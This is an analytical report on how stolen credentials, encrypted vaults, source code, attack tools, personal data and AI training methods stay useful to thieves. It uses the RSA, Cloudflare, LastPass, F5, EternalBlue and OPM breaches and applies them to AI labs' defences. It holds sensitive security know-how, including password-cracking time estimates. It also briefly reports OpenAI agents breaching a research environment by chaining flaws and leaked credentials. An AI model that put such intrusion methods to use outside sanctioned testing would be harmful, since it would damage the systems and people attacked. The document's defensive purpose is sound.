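Customers in March had to decide what to replace without knowing what the thieves had. On 28 May, more than ten weeks after the letter, Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011) that he could not tell whether companies should get new tokens, change employees' PINs or isolate their administrative servers. New tokens help if the thieves have seeds, while changing PINs and isolating servers matter more if the thieves are looking for the information that connects seeds to people.

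Goulden said that RSA had given defence companies and government agencies further advice, including token replacement, because it thought they were the likely targets. Alexander said that Cyber Command recognised the danger immediately and oversaw the replacement of every RSA token in the Defense Department. A year later, he had seen no intrusion into the department's networks related to the theft, and he partly credited the replacement. Lockheed had also planned to replace its tokens, but sped this up only after the attack.

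It is hard to say how much sooner other customers would have acted after a clearer letter. Some would have kept their tokens anyway, as most did after June. But EMC's account suggests that the delay was unnecessary. Goulden told investors that the Lockheed attack had not changed the risk to customers, and that RSA had expanded its offer because customers had become more worried. If so, RSA had as much reason to offer new tokens in March as in June.

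RSA said it withheld details so as not to help other attackers. Bellovin thought that attackers able to break into RSA could work out how to use what they had taken. His argument is persuasive about the original thieves. Other criminals could have learned from a fuller letter that there were seeds worth buying, but they would still have had to find the thieves. RSA's silence left tens of thousands of customers to guess. RSA could have said the seeds were at risk without explaining how it stored them or how the intruders had found them.

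The one good reason to replace the tokens slowly was that RSA could not make and deliver millions of them at once. Alexander told the committee that RSA replaced tokens in order of priority, with the Defense Department among the first. But companies that had to wait could have protected themselves better in the meantime if they had known about the risk to their seeds, for example by requiring a second check for remote logins or allowing them only from a few locations.

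An AI lab could be in RSA's position. Its customers use secret keys to connect their software to its models, and the lab may store these keys or records that help someone misuse them. After a theft, customers need to know which keys to replace and by what date. A general warning to be careful would leave them without that information, as RSA's customers were in March 2011.

### Credentials that stay valid after a theft

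In October 2023 an intruder got into the customer support system of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and took files that included customers' credentials. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, noticed the theft on 18 October and replaced almost all of its affected credentials. It missed one access token and the credentials for three service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people, because its staff mistakenly thought that nothing was using them any more.

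An intruder began using the missed credentials on 14 November, according to Cloudflare's account, *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (2024). The intruder read pages on Cloudflare's internal wiki, looked through its bug database and reached its source code. Cloudflare detected the intrusion on 23 November and cut off access the next day, 37 days after it noticed the Okta theft. It then replaced more than 5,000 credentials for its production systems. It also treated 76 code repositories as stolen, although it could not confirm that the intruder had copied them.

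Cloudflare's mistake was small relative to the size of the job. Suppose a company has a 0.1% chance of overlooking each credential, independent of the others. If it replaces 1,000 credentials, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 5,000, the chance is over 99%. A lab that replaces thousands of credentials should expect to miss some, so it needs a way to find them. It can watch for logins with credentials that should no longer exist. It can also cancel whole classes of credentials at once instead of working through a list.

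This problem is worse when the owner doesn't know about the theft. In 2024 thieves used stolen user names and passwords to take data from customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data in the cloud. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigated the thefts, found no evidence that the thieves had got the credentials by breaking into Snowflake itself (*UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion*, 2024). They had got them from malicious software that collects saved passwords from infected computers.

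Mandiant and Snowflake told roughly 165 organisations that they might have been affected. At least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had credentials that had already leaked, and the earliest malware infection dated from November 2020. A password stolen then and used when the thefts began in April 2024 would have been exposed for about 41 months. The affected accounts did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a token, so the thieves needed only the old password.

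Cloudflare needed a better inventory to keep track of its four stolen credentials. Snowflake's customers needed passwords that expired automatically, since few of them could have known that a contractor's computer had leaked a password years before. If a password expires every 90 days, a thief who steals it at a random time can use it for 45 days on average and at most 90. Expiry is less useful if the malicious software that stole the password is still on the computer, because it can collect the new password too.

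### How often to reset: the FlipIt game

How often a company should replace its credentials depends on how often attackers get new ones. *FlipIt: The Game of "Stealthy Takeover"* (2013), by Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest, studies this problem.

In the game FlipIt, a defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, such as a password reset by the defender or a new break-in by the attacker. Players can't see who has control until they move, so a defender may reset a password that nobody has stolen. Each player's score is the share of time they spend in control, minus a penalty for each move.

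Suppose the defender resets the password every 30 days and the attacker breaks in every 60 days, and that neither knows the other's timing. Each break-in happens at a random point between two resets, so the attacker keeps control for 15 days on average. This happens once every 60 days, which gives the attacker control for 15/60, or 25%, of the time. In general, if the defender resets every D days and the attacker breaks in every A days, with A at least as long as D, the attacker's share is

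D / (2A).

If the attacker breaks in more often than the defender resets, each reset gives the defender control for an average of A/2 days before the next break-in, so the attacker's share is 1 − A/(2D). The table assumes the attacker breaks in every 60 days.

| Defender resets every | Attacker's share of time in control |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 6% |
| 30 days | 25% |
| 60 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 67% |

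An attacker who learns the defender's schedule can keep control for longer. If resets happen on the first of every month, an attacker who breaks in every second month can do so just after a reset and hold control for about half the time, instead of about a quarter with random timing. Resets at irregular intervals make this harder. Frequent resets can also discourage attacks. A break-in gives the attacker control for at most the time between resets, so if breaking in costs more than that control is worth, the attacker does better to stop.

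FlipIt works well for resources that an attacker must keep controlling to benefit from, such as a server used to send spam. It does not model stolen information properly. The attacker in the first example loses control at each reset but keeps everything copied in the previous 15 days. Weekly resets would cut the attacker's share of control to 6%, but a page of notes on a training method takes seconds to copy, so the attacker could steal it in the first break-in.

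Resets can still slow the theft of something very large. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and the lab's equipment limits data leaving the protected network to one gigabyte an hour. Copying the weights would take 1,000 hours, or about 42 days of continuous access. An attacker who had control 25% of the time would need about 167 days, and one who had control 6% of the time would need about two years, even if they could resume each time from where they had stopped. The lab would have many more chances to notice the copying. Without the limit on outgoing data, the attacker might finish during a single stay, and the resets would make little difference.

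### What an AI lab can rotate

A lab should remove the intruder from its systems before it starts rotating credentials. Otherwise the intruder may record the new passwords as staff create them. Employees should set the new passwords on computers that the lab has checked. The lab should replace every credential the intruder could have reached.

Employees' passwords, login sessions and security tokens are usually the easiest to replace, because a few central systems control them. The lab can make users log in again by cancelling every session, or only the affected ones, as OpenAI did after the Hacktron intrusion.

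Service account credentials are harder to replace. The accounts often have wide access, nobody logs in to them by hand, and staff may hesitate to change a password when they don't know what will stop working. Cloudflare's missed credentials show why a lab should not exempt accounts it believes are unused. Deleting such an account is better than leaving it alone, and if something breaks, the lab learns that the account was in use.

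Passwords and keys also turn up in source code, chat messages, internal wikis and old support files. An intruder who copies a repository gets any keys written into it, including ones that staff deleted years ago, because the repository keeps earlier versions. The lab should search every past version, not just the current files, and replace every working key it finds. It should also replace keys it has given to suppliers, since an intruder at a supplier can use them without entering the lab's own network.

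A lab needs other people's cooperation to replace the keys that it issues to customers or uses to prove that its software is genuine. A customer who has built a product on the lab's models must put the new key into that product before the old one stops working, or the product will fail. The lab can let both keys work for a short time, but a thief can still use the old key until the lab cancels it. Software that accepts the lab's old signing key may also need an update before it rejects programs that a thief has signed. The lab can reasonably give the most sensitive customers new keys first, but it should tell every affected customer about the theft at the same time.

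Changing an encryption key protects whatever the lab encrypts with the new key, but not the encrypted files a thief has already copied, because the old key still opens them.

The lab should also keep a record of cancelled credentials and set an alarm for any attempt to use them. Some of these alarms will come from programs that somebody forgot to update. But an attempt from an unfamiliar network would be good evidence that somebody had stolen the credential, and it might be the lab's first sign of the theft.

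For each credential, the lab should check the logs for its exposure window, which starts on the earliest date a thief could have taken it.

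## Stolen material that helps attackers after keys are changed

Thieves who lose access when a lab replaces its credentials still have everything they copied. Encrypted files, source code, attack tools and personal data can all help them attack again, sometimes many years later. Each kind of material loses its usefulness in a different way, though some personal data stays useful forever.

### Encrypted files

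LastPass is a password manager that stores each customer's passwords and private notes in an encrypted file called a vault. In August and September 2022, thieves copied a backup of roughly 30 million vaults, according to *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*, an analysis by the cryptocurrency-tracking company TRM Labs.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later fined LastPass £1.2 million. Its *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes how the theft began with a smaller one in August, when an intruder took over a software developer's laptop and copied 14 of the company's roughly 200 code repositories. These contained an encrypted key to the customer backup, and only four senior employees held the second key needed to decrypt it. LastPass replaced the passwords and keys that the intruder could read, and by 18 August it had also replaced the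 keys that controlled access to its cloud storage. It did not replace the encrypted key because it believed the intruder could not decrypt it.

Two days later an intruder exported the work vault of one of those four employees, an engineer whose home computer the intruder had infected through an outdated media program. The vault held the second key and a storage key, which, together with the encrypted key from the first theft, opened the backup. If LastPass had moved the backup to a new key in August, the stolen encrypted key would probably have been useless. A lab should therefore treat a key as stolen if a thief has copied it, even in encrypted form.

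The vaults inside the backup had their own encryption. When a customer types the master password, LastPass's software on the customer's device runs it through a hash function many times to produce the key to the vault. LastPass never receives the master password. But a thief who has the vault can guess a password, repeat the calculation and see whether the result opens the vault. No website limits the number of guesses, and a second login code doesn't help because the thief never logs in.

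More rounds of hashing make each guess slower. Wladimir Palant, the software developer who created Adblock Plus, estimated that one powerful graphics card would need about a year to crack an average password protected by 500 rounds, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023), a security news site. The time rises in proportion to the number of rounds and falls in proportion to the number of cards, so his estimate can be scaled to LastPass's later settings and to a thief with 1,000 cards.

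| Rounds of hashing | Which LastPass accounts | One graphics card | 1,000 graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Some of the oldest | 1 year | 9 hours |
| 5,000 | New accounts by 2013 | 10 years | 4 days |
| 100,100 | New accounts from February 2018 | 200 years | 10 weeks |
| 600,000 | New accounts from 2023 | 1,200 years | 14 months |

A longer password helps more than extra hashing rounds. Going from 5,000 to 600,000 rounds multiplies the thief's work by 120, while each extra random character multiplies it by about 95. LastPass raised its standards for new customers but left many old accounts with few rounds and short passwords.

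In September 2023 LastPass told customers with short master passwords that they would have to choose one of at least 12 characters. A new master password changes the key to the vault on its servers, but the thieves' copy still opens with the password the customer had in 2022. LastPass's chief executive, Karim Toubba, acknowledged that the change was not meant to address vaults already stolen.

The old copy becomes useless to the thieves only if the customer sets a new password at every website listed in the vault before they guess the master password. Anyone who knows a cryptocurrency wallet's seed phrase, a list of words that generates its keys, can take the money. The phrase cannot be changed, so the owner has to create a new wallet and transfer the funds. The website addresses in the vaults were not separately encrypted, so thieves could pick out customers who used cryptocurrency exchanges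 and attack their vaults first.

In December 2022, LastPass told customers who followed its default settings that they did not need to do anything, because guessing their passwords would take millions of years. It told customers with weaker settings to consider changing the passwords in their vaults. LastPass's CEO, Karim Toubba, later defended this advice by saying that most customers had followed the recommendations. He may have been right, but if 1% of 30 million vaults had weak passwords, thieves could still open 300,000.

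### The thefts traced to LastPass

Security researchers Nick Bax and Taylor Monahan worked with dozens of people who had each lost at least $100,000 in cryptocurrency. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), none appeared to have suffered the email or phone takeovers that usually come before such a theft. All had at some point kept a seed phrase in their LastPass notes.

US Secret Service agents reached a similar conclusion about a theft of about $150 million on 30 January 2024, 16 months after the thieves finished copying the vaults. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025) says that the victim's wallet keys were in a password manager that was breached twice in 2022, and that a preliminary check of the devices with access to it found no sign of intrusion. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* gives one investigator's figure of $12.38 million taken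 from LastPass users on 16 and 17 December 2024. TRM Labs traced about $28 million from late 2024 and early 2025, and another $7 million from September 2025, three years after the copying.

LastPass says nobody has shown it conclusive evidence linking its breach to the thefts. The ICO saw no evidence that the thieves had read the encrypted contents of any vault, but it was investigating LastPass's security, not the thefts from customers' wallets. The case for a link is circumstantial, since it depends on ruling out other explanations. It is weaker for the $150 million theft than for the others, because the colleague who looked after the victim's keys described the master password as long and unique. The colleague may have overestimated the password's strength, or the thieves may have got the keys some other way. Across dozens of victims, though, cracked vaults are the most likely explanation.

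If a thief may have taken an AI lab's encrypted backups, copies of employees' password vaults or encrypted model weights, the lab should find out how the key to each file was made. If the key came from a password that a person chose, the lab should assume that the thief will open the file, and it should replace whatever contents it can. If a computer generated a random 256-bit key, the thief cannot feasibly guess it and must obtain the key itself. The lab can then still protect the stolen file by moving its own data to a new key and destroying every copy of the old one. This works only if the thief does not already have the old key and no forgotten copy remains in a backup.

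### Traffic recorded for a future computer

Recorded network traffic can become readable in a similar way, but over a longer period. Two computers opening an encrypted connection usually agree on a key using methods that rely on mathematical problems too hard for today's computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the older methods with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a machine, but an intelligence agency can record traffic today and keep it until one exists, a practice known as "store now, decrypt later".

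The US standards agency NIST published the first replacement methods designed to resist quantum computers in August 2024. A lab that adopts them protects only the connections it makes afterwards. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test for how urgent the change is. Let x be the number of years the information must stay secret, y the number of years the organisation needs to switch methods, and z the number of years until a suitable machine exists. An organisation has a problem if

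x + y > z.

Suppose a lab needs two years to switch to post-quantum encryption, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is ten years away. A training method that matters for two years would be safe from that computer, because 2 + 2 is less than 10. An employee's medical history, which may be sensitive for 40 years, would not be. Switching can't protect traffic that somebody has already recorded, so that traffic is at risk if its contents still matter when the computer arrives. Most of a lab's technical secrets probably won't matter by then. The 256-bit encryption on LastPass's vaults would withstand every known quantum attack, and their weak point is the customer's password.

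### Source code and lists of unfixed flaws

The US company F5 makes BIG-IP, a range of products that direct and protect traffic to large organisations' websites and applications. On 9 August 2025, F5 discovered that an intruder had been in its systems. *F5 Breach* (Underhill, 2025) quotes an advisory in which the company confirmed that the intruder had copied parts of BIG-IP's source code, along with information about flaws it had not yet disclosed. F5 has attributed the attack to a nation-state. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that the intrusion has been linked to a China-based espionage group, and that the thieves also took details of how some customers had set up their equipment.

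F5 disclosed the theft on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it. According to Daily Security Review's *F5 Admits Hackers Stole BIG-IP Source Code and Undisclosed Vulnerabilities* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to install the latest updates by 22 October. By then, the thieves had had the list of vulnerabilities for at least 74 days. More than 600,000 computers reachable from the internet were behind BIG-IP equipment, according to *Threat Brief* (2025) by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

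Help Net Security's *F5 data breach* (2025) reports that F5 knew of no critical undisclosed flaws and no attacks that used the undisclosed flaws. This is only partly reassuring, because attacks may have gone unnoticed. F5 also declined to tell Help Net Security how long the intruders had been inside its systems.

A description of a known flaw is useless against customers who have installed the patch. Source code stays useful longer because it shows how the whole product works, including how it handles incoming data and where it fails to check that data. A thief can search the code for flaws that F5 has not found and so cannot patch. The stolen list of known flaws makes this search easier, since programmers often repeat a mistake elsewhere in the same product.

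Such flaws can stay secret for years. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 of them for RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), using data from a private group that found flaws and wrote programs to exploit them. On average, a flaw became public 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter took more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stock. At that rate, they would expose about 16% of a thief's collection in three years.

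These figures come from a single group and mostly concern widely used software, which many outsiders examine. Nobody outside an AI lab normally examines its private code, so a flaw there could last even longer. But a fast-growing lab rewrites a lot of its code, which can remove flaws by accident.

### AI agents and old code

Reuters suggested in a November 2026 article carried by NDTV that OpenAI's main code repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, but that AI agents can now sift through it. The article gives no source for either point and describes no test.

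AI may have made reading stolen code much cheaper. An engineer who reads 300 lines an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 83 years to read a repository of 50 million lines once. At ten tokens a line (tokens are the pieces of text that AI models process) and $5 per million tokens, a model could read it for $2,500. Twenty passes would cost $50,000. This rough comparison overstates the model's advantage, because a skilled thief would search for promising files instead of reading everything, and a model that reads every line may still misunderstand the program. But the cost difference is so large that the claim about sifting is plausible even if these assumptions are far off.

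Automated systems have also found flaws in large amounts of code in tests. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, they analysed about 54 million lines of code and found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 a task. Models have improved a great deal since then. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 combined several weaknesses, including previously unknown flaws and credentials leaked online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. Agents can therefore already find a working key in leaked material and use it in an attack, and could do the same with old stolen data. According to the same article, an OpenAI product found 13 security problems on the personal website of the company's president, Greg Brockman, in about 15 minutes. This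 is weaker evidence, because a personal website is a much easier target than a lab's repository and OpenAI sells the product.

Complexity is more likely to have limited what thieves did with stolen code than to have deterred them from stealing it. A repository is easy to copy whether or not the thief understands it, and a state agency can store the copy and hire people to read it. If complexity did limit thieves in this way, somebody who copied a lab's code in 2023 and made little use of it may get much more out of the same files now. They could search for flaws, forgotten keys, or training methods that no human reader had time to find.

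Stolen code becomes less useful to attackers as the lab's own code changes. Suppose thieves copied code with 100 exploitable flaws in late 2023, and ordinary repairs and rewriting have since removed 30% of the remaining flaws each year. About 34 would be left after three years. If the lab searches its code with AI and finds 70% of those, about ten remain. Those ten are also likely to be harder for the thieves to find, because similar tools tend to find the same flaws.

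A lab therefore gains by searching its code for flaws before thieves do, with a better model than they have. OpenAI has said that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind the most capable models in hacking ability. Thieves can run such a model on their own computers without showing the stolen code to a company that might recognise it. The lab's search should include old services that nobody maintains, since these are the most likely to match the stolen code.

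A lab searching its own code has an easier task than F5 because it can repair its internal systems without waiting for customers. In the November 2026 post that Mediafax reproduces, OpenAI announced another round of internal security work and offered outsiders up to $172,000 for exceptional findings. Both measures could remove flaws that earlier thieves might still use, but someone who exploited a flaw last year may already have used it to gain another way in.

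### Attack tools

EternalBlue was a program that exploited a flaw in how Microsoft Windows shared files over a network. It let an attacker run software on another computer without its user clicking on anything. The US National Security Agency (NSA) is widely believed to have written it but has not confirmed this. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017, along with other tools apparently taken from the NSA. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, reportedly after the NSA warned the company.

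On 12 May, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, attackers launched WannaCry, which encrypted people's files and demanded money to unlock them. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that it hit more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. In England it affected about a third of National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Many victims had not installed the patch. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014 and did not release a public patch for it until after the attack began. In late June, another attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue.

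The NSA's reported warning helped, because without it every computer with the flaw would have been exposed when the tool became public. But a repair protects only the computers that receive it. A tool also takes far less skill to use than source code does, so many more attackers can use it. WannaCry's creators did not have to find the flaw or work out how to exploit it.

An AI lab may hold similar material, including programs that test its models' hacking ability, methods for bypassing their safeguards, and details of flaws its models have found in other companies' software. If a thief takes details of those flaws, the lab should immediately tell the software's makers which ones were exposed, as the NSA reportedly told Microsoft. The lab can update its own safeguards to block a stolen bypass method, but it cannot fix copies of models that people have already downloaded.

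The weights of a model that is good at hacking are harder to deal with than EternalBlue, which depended on one flaw, so a single repair could defeat it. A stolen model can look for new flaws in any software its user chooses, and no update removes that ability. The lab can still reduce the damage by using its own copy to find flaws before the thief does and reporting them to the people who can repair them. As they make repairs, the stolen model will have fewer easy targets.

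### Personal data

In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, announced that intruders had stolen background check records on 21.5 million people. These included federal employees, contractors, people who had applied for jobs, and about 1.8 million others, mainly applicants' spouses and partners. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, wrongly describes the victims as more than 20 million federal employees.

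Background checks cover subjects such as debts, drug use, mental health, relatives and foreign contacts. The Cipher Brief article argues that an adversary could combine these records with data on nearly 80 million people stolen from the health insurer Anthem and the financial histories of about 145 million Americans stolen from the credit agency Equifax. The combined data could show who has access to secrets, who is short of money and who might give in to pressure. The article cites no case of this happening, and its writers are building a secure communications product. The method is still credible, because intelligence agencies have long looked for these weaknesses when recruiting people.

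The thieves also took fingerprints. OPM first put the number of people affected at 1.1 million, and in September 2015 raised it to 5.6 million. It said that the ability to misuse fingerprints was limited at the time but could grow as technology developed. People can't change their fingerprints as they can a password, so decades later the stolen prints could still help someone defeat a fingerprint lock or identify an intelligence officer who travels under another name. OPM offered victims credit monitoring, which can detect a loan taken out in their name but doesn't protect against either of these uses.

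An AI lab's files on its employees are less sensitive than OPM's, but they usually include salaries, home addresses, immigration status and family members. Some labs may also hold fingerprints or face scans for door locks. This information can help someone decide whom to approach. The OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI company, according to NDTV. Nothing suggests that stolen personal data played a part, but a recruiter who knew which engineers were unhappy with their pay or had family in the recruiter's country would waste less time.

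The lab cannot change an employee's birth date or fingerprint, but it can stop accepting them on their own as proof of identity. A help desk that resets passwords for callers who know an employee's birth date and home address should instead require a physical security key or call back on a number already on file. A door that opens with a fingerprint should also require a card. These changes work even if the data was stolen years ago, as long as the lab makes them before somebody uses the data.

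Approaches to employees are harder to stop. The lab should tell each employee exactly what a thief may know about them, because an unwarned employee may take a stranger's knowledge of their career or debts as a sign of a genuine connection. It should tell former employees too, since they may still know valuable methods.

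## How long stolen technical knowledge stays valuable

A lab cannot revoke a stolen training method the way it can reset a stolen password. The method still loses value as other people learn it or find a better one. A rival that had already found the method gains nothing by stealing it. For any other rival, the direct head start lasts about as long as it would have taken to learn or develop the method without the theft.

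The value of a stolen method also depends on how long it takes to put to use. Suppose a rival steals a method in January and spends five months training a model with it, finishing in June. Without the theft, the rival would have learned the method from a paper in September. With the paper's explanations and code, it would have needed only two months to train the model, finishing in November. The theft gave the rival the method eight months early, but the model only five months early.

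### The same measure in court

Judges estimate how long stolen technical knowledge stays valuable when they decide how long to bar someone from using a stolen trade secret. An early example is *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* (1965), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, in a dispute over tape recorders. Mincom, a division of the company now called 3M, had spent four years developing a recorder that kept its tape moving at an unusually steady speed. In 1962 the engineer in charge left, founded Winston Research with Mincom's former sales manager, and hired many of the technicians who had worked on the machine. Winston built an equally accurate recorder in about 14 months.

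The lower court banned Winston from using Mincom's design for two years. Mincom wanted a permanent ban, or at least a longer one, because it had needed four years to build its machine and Winston had needed only 14 months. Winston wanted no ban, since Mincom's own sales and demonstrations would soon make the design public. The appeals court rejected both positions and held that the ban should last about as long as an honest competitor would need to build such a machine after the design became public. The judges thought 14 months was a fair measure of that time but accepted two years, partly because outsiders would also need time to work out how Mincom's machine fitted together.

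The court also left out what Winston's engineers could have known without Mincom. According to expert testimony, any technician in the field would have chosen the same general approach, with light moving parts and fast electronic speed control. Only the detailed specifications were secret. An AI lab can likewise set aside what a competent rival could have learned from papers, then estimate how long the rival would have needed to work out the rest.

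The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, contains the same rule. According to its official comments (reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency), a ban on using a stolen secret should last only long enough to remove the "lead time" gained over honest competitors. In one example, company B steals a secret from company A, and a court bans B from using it. Company C then lawfully discovers the secret by taking A's product apart. The ban can end once B's lead time is gone, because everybody who could profit from the secret now knows it.

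Courts seldom calculate how long a head start lasts. *An Empirical Analysis of Permanent Injunction Life in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (Oswald, 2024) covers federal trial court cases from 2009 to 2022 and found that most of the injunctions had no time limit. Just over 20% had a fixed length, which averaged slightly under two and a half years. In most cases neither side asked for more precision. Courts also disagree about what a head start includes. According to LexBlog, some count only the time needed to discover the secret, while others add the time needed to turn it into a product. The legal rule therefore helps define a head start, but it is weak evidence that anyone can measure one accurately.

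### When a foreign state has the secret

A court order can end a head start early if the thief obeys it, but a foreign state usually doesn't have to. In the Ninth Circuit's *Broidy Capital Management v. State of Qatar* (2020), an American investor and his firm alleged that Qatari agents had hacked their servers, stolen confidential information and leaked it to the press. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because US law gave Qatar immunity. The law firm Curtis (2021) notes that the judges distinguished between harming a commercial rival and harming a political opponent. A lab that sued a state for stealing its methods to benefit a national AI company might therefore have a better argument, though it would still need to prove who took them.

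State-owned companies have less protection, but prosecuting them can still achieve little, as the case against China's Pangang Group shows. US prosecutors accused Pangang and three subsidiaries of obtaining the chemical company DuPont's secret process for making a white pigment. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes years of argument over whether prosecutors had properly delivered the summonses. In *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd* (2025), the Ninth Circuit again denied the companies immunity. Their trial began on 7 July 2026, and a week later the Justice Department permanently dropped the charges without explaining why. Prosecutors had earlier convicted Walter Liew, the California engineer who supplied the process, and he was sentenced to 15 years in prison. US police could arrest Liew, but they could not have reached a foreign ministry or laboratory in the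 same way.

Late discovery and slow investigations can also leave a victim too late to sue. The model law on trade secrets and the equivalent federal statute both give a victim three years from when it discovers the theft or reasonably should have. OpenAI knew about its forum breach by April 2023, so its time to sue the hacker under these laws has probably run out, unless a court decides that the three years began later. A lab should therefore assume that a stolen method stays in use until it is out of date.

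### How quickly training methods age

Algorithmic efficiency describes how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of computing power. Suppose that better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of g each year. After t years, the original methods have only

g^(−t)

of the efficiency of the newest ones. If g is 3, a method that was the best available a year ago now needs three times as much computing power as the best current method, and one from two years ago needs nine times as much.

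Estimates of g vary a great deal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about 3, from earlier research by Anson Ho and others. A later estimate is about 6. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They used these to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then described each model with

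C = k log F + b

where C is its capability, F is the computing power used to train it, k shows how much extra computing power helps, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained models of different sizes with the same recipe, so differences in capability came mainly from computing power. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

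Their estimates range from 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. Two of the Llama generations gave central estimates of 4 and 5, but Llama 3.1 gave 20. The researchers were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked only at models with the best methods of their time, instead of the most capable models, they got about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. This second approach may fit a leading lab's secrets better, but it relies on the same uncertain values of k.

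The table shows how much efficiency stolen methods keep for three values of g. The last row covers the period from April 2023, when OpenAI executives told staff about the breach, to December 2026.

| Time since the theft | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 58% | 41% | 33% |
| 1 year | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| 2 years | 11% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 3 years 8 months | 1.8% | 0.14% | 0.03% |

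For the OpenAI breach, t is about 3.67, so the stolen methods would have about 1/56 of today's efficiency if g is 3, and about 1/700 if g is 6. If OpenAI now needs 1,000 chips running for a month to train a certain model, a thief using only its methods from early 2023 would need about 56,000 chips for a month at g = 3, or 700,000 at g = 6. At the ends of the range from Ho and colleagues, the stolen methods would have kept their full value or less than a millionth of it. Keeping full value is hard to believe, because it would mean that nobody had improved training methods in nearly four years.

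The formula assumes that g is constant, but progress has been uneven. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, although part of that came from larger training runs. The formula also assumes that methods improve equally fast for small and large models, which the researchers could not test. If AI systems start to do much of the research, methods may improve faster, which would make stolen ones go out of date sooner.

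A more important assumption is that the thief took everything the lab knew and learned nothing afterwards. The OpenAI hacker copied details from employees' discussions, which may have covered only some of the company's methods. But any serious rival has learned a great deal since 2023 without stealing it. For such a rival, the useful comparison is between the stolen methods and its own current ones.

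### How far behind other developers are

Public models give a rough idea of how long a rival would need to catch up without stealing anything. Open-weight models are especially useful for this because outsiders can easily test them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

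The gap seems to be larger in hacking. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well as an Anthropic model from February on narrow tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks, which put it four to seven months behind. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier models. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months using the newer GLM-5.3. On a broader range of tests, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones.

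If a rival is seven months behind and steals a lab's current methods, it gains up to about seven months. Seven months of progress is equivalent to having 1.9 times as much computing power at g = 3 and 2.8 times as much at g = 6. At g = 3, that rival's own methods today would already be about 30 times as efficient as those a thief took from OpenAI in April 2023, and at g = 6 they would be about 250 times as efficient. The rival would therefore have no reason to train a model with the stolen 2023 recipe as a whole.

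The head start from the 2023 theft may have lasted longer than seven months, because rivals were further behind then. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the first open model to match GPT-4 was a Llama 3 model, more than a year after GPT-4's release. A thief who got all of GPT-4's methods could therefore have had a head start of a year or more. Rivals later caught up faster. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later. A release can speed up rivals even if it explains little, because it shows them that the approach works.

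These gaps are a rough limit on a thief's head start, and some of the errors make that limit too low. Labs usually test and improve a method for months before they release a model that uses it, so a thief who copies the method on the day the lab discovers it could gain those months as well as the public gap. Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. The analysis *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Its private results could exaggerate the gap, though, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may not run them well.

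Some of rivals' progress may also come from copying. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that Chinese developers would be about 13 months behind if computing power alone determined the gap. It attributes much of the difference between that estimate and the smaller measured gap to distillation from American models. Blocking distillation would therefore make a lab's stolen methods more valuable to a rival, because the rival would need longer to catch up without them. If Chinese developers have also used stolen methods, the measured gap would understate how long they would have needed on their own. Nobody outside those companies can tell how much of their progress came from theft.

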